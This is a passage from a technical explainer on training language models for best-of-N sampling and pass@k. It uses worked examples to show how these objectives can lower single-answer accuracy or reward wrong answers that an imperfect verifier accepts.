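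### Copying the best answer or training for the selection

Best-of-N sampling is a very simple search. The model writes N answers, and a verifier, which may be a learned model, picks one. A developer can train the model to copy the selected answers, as AlphaZero's network copies its search. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of this makes the model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the original model. A developer can instead keep the selection step and train the model so that the selected answer gets a higher reward, which is closer to AlphaZeroES.

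The two approaches emphasize different problems. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, N is 10 and the verifier is perfect. Copying the selected answers pushes the single-answer success rate from 50% towards 99.9%. This is useful if the model will later give only one answer, but the ten-answer system already succeeds 99.9% of the time. Training for the selection would therefore put more weight on other problems.

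*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) developed imitation and reinforcement learning methods for training models to be used with best-of-N sampling. Picking the maximum blocks ordinary gradients, as it does in tree search, so the methods had to work around this step. The trained models performed better with best-of-N sampling and learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones, which resembles the balance between exploitation and exploration that PUCT sets by formula.

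### What pass@k training can cost

The main drawback of optimizing pass@k is that single answers can get worse. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that pass@1 and pass@k never move in opposite directions on any one problem. Across many problems they can, because pass@k gives more weight to hard problems and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 0.80 to 0.70 and raises it on a hard one from 0.10 to 0.15. Average pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.90, but average pass@1, the success rate for a user who reads only one answer, falls from 0.45 to 0.425.

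Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. At least one of 100 answers will be correct 63% of the time, but a system that picks at random from the accepted answers will return a correct one only 17% of the time. Pass@k is the score of the whole system when Lean is the verifier, but it is another proxy when the verifier is unreliable. Training on it can then increase the variety of wrong answers without improving the answer the user gets.

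DeepSeek-R1's results on the 2024 AIME show a milder form of this gap. At least one of 64 answers was correct for 90.0% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 86.7%. Majority voting needs no verifier, but it can discard a correct answer that the model rarely produces.

Independent answers may not be the best use of the computation either. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, Moalla and colleagues found that continuing one long attempt could cost less per solution than starting again several times. A long attempt can build on Lean's error messages and its own partial results, which separate samples don't share with each other. Training for pass@k teaches a model to make independent attempts that succeed at least once, which is a different skill from repairing a failed proof.
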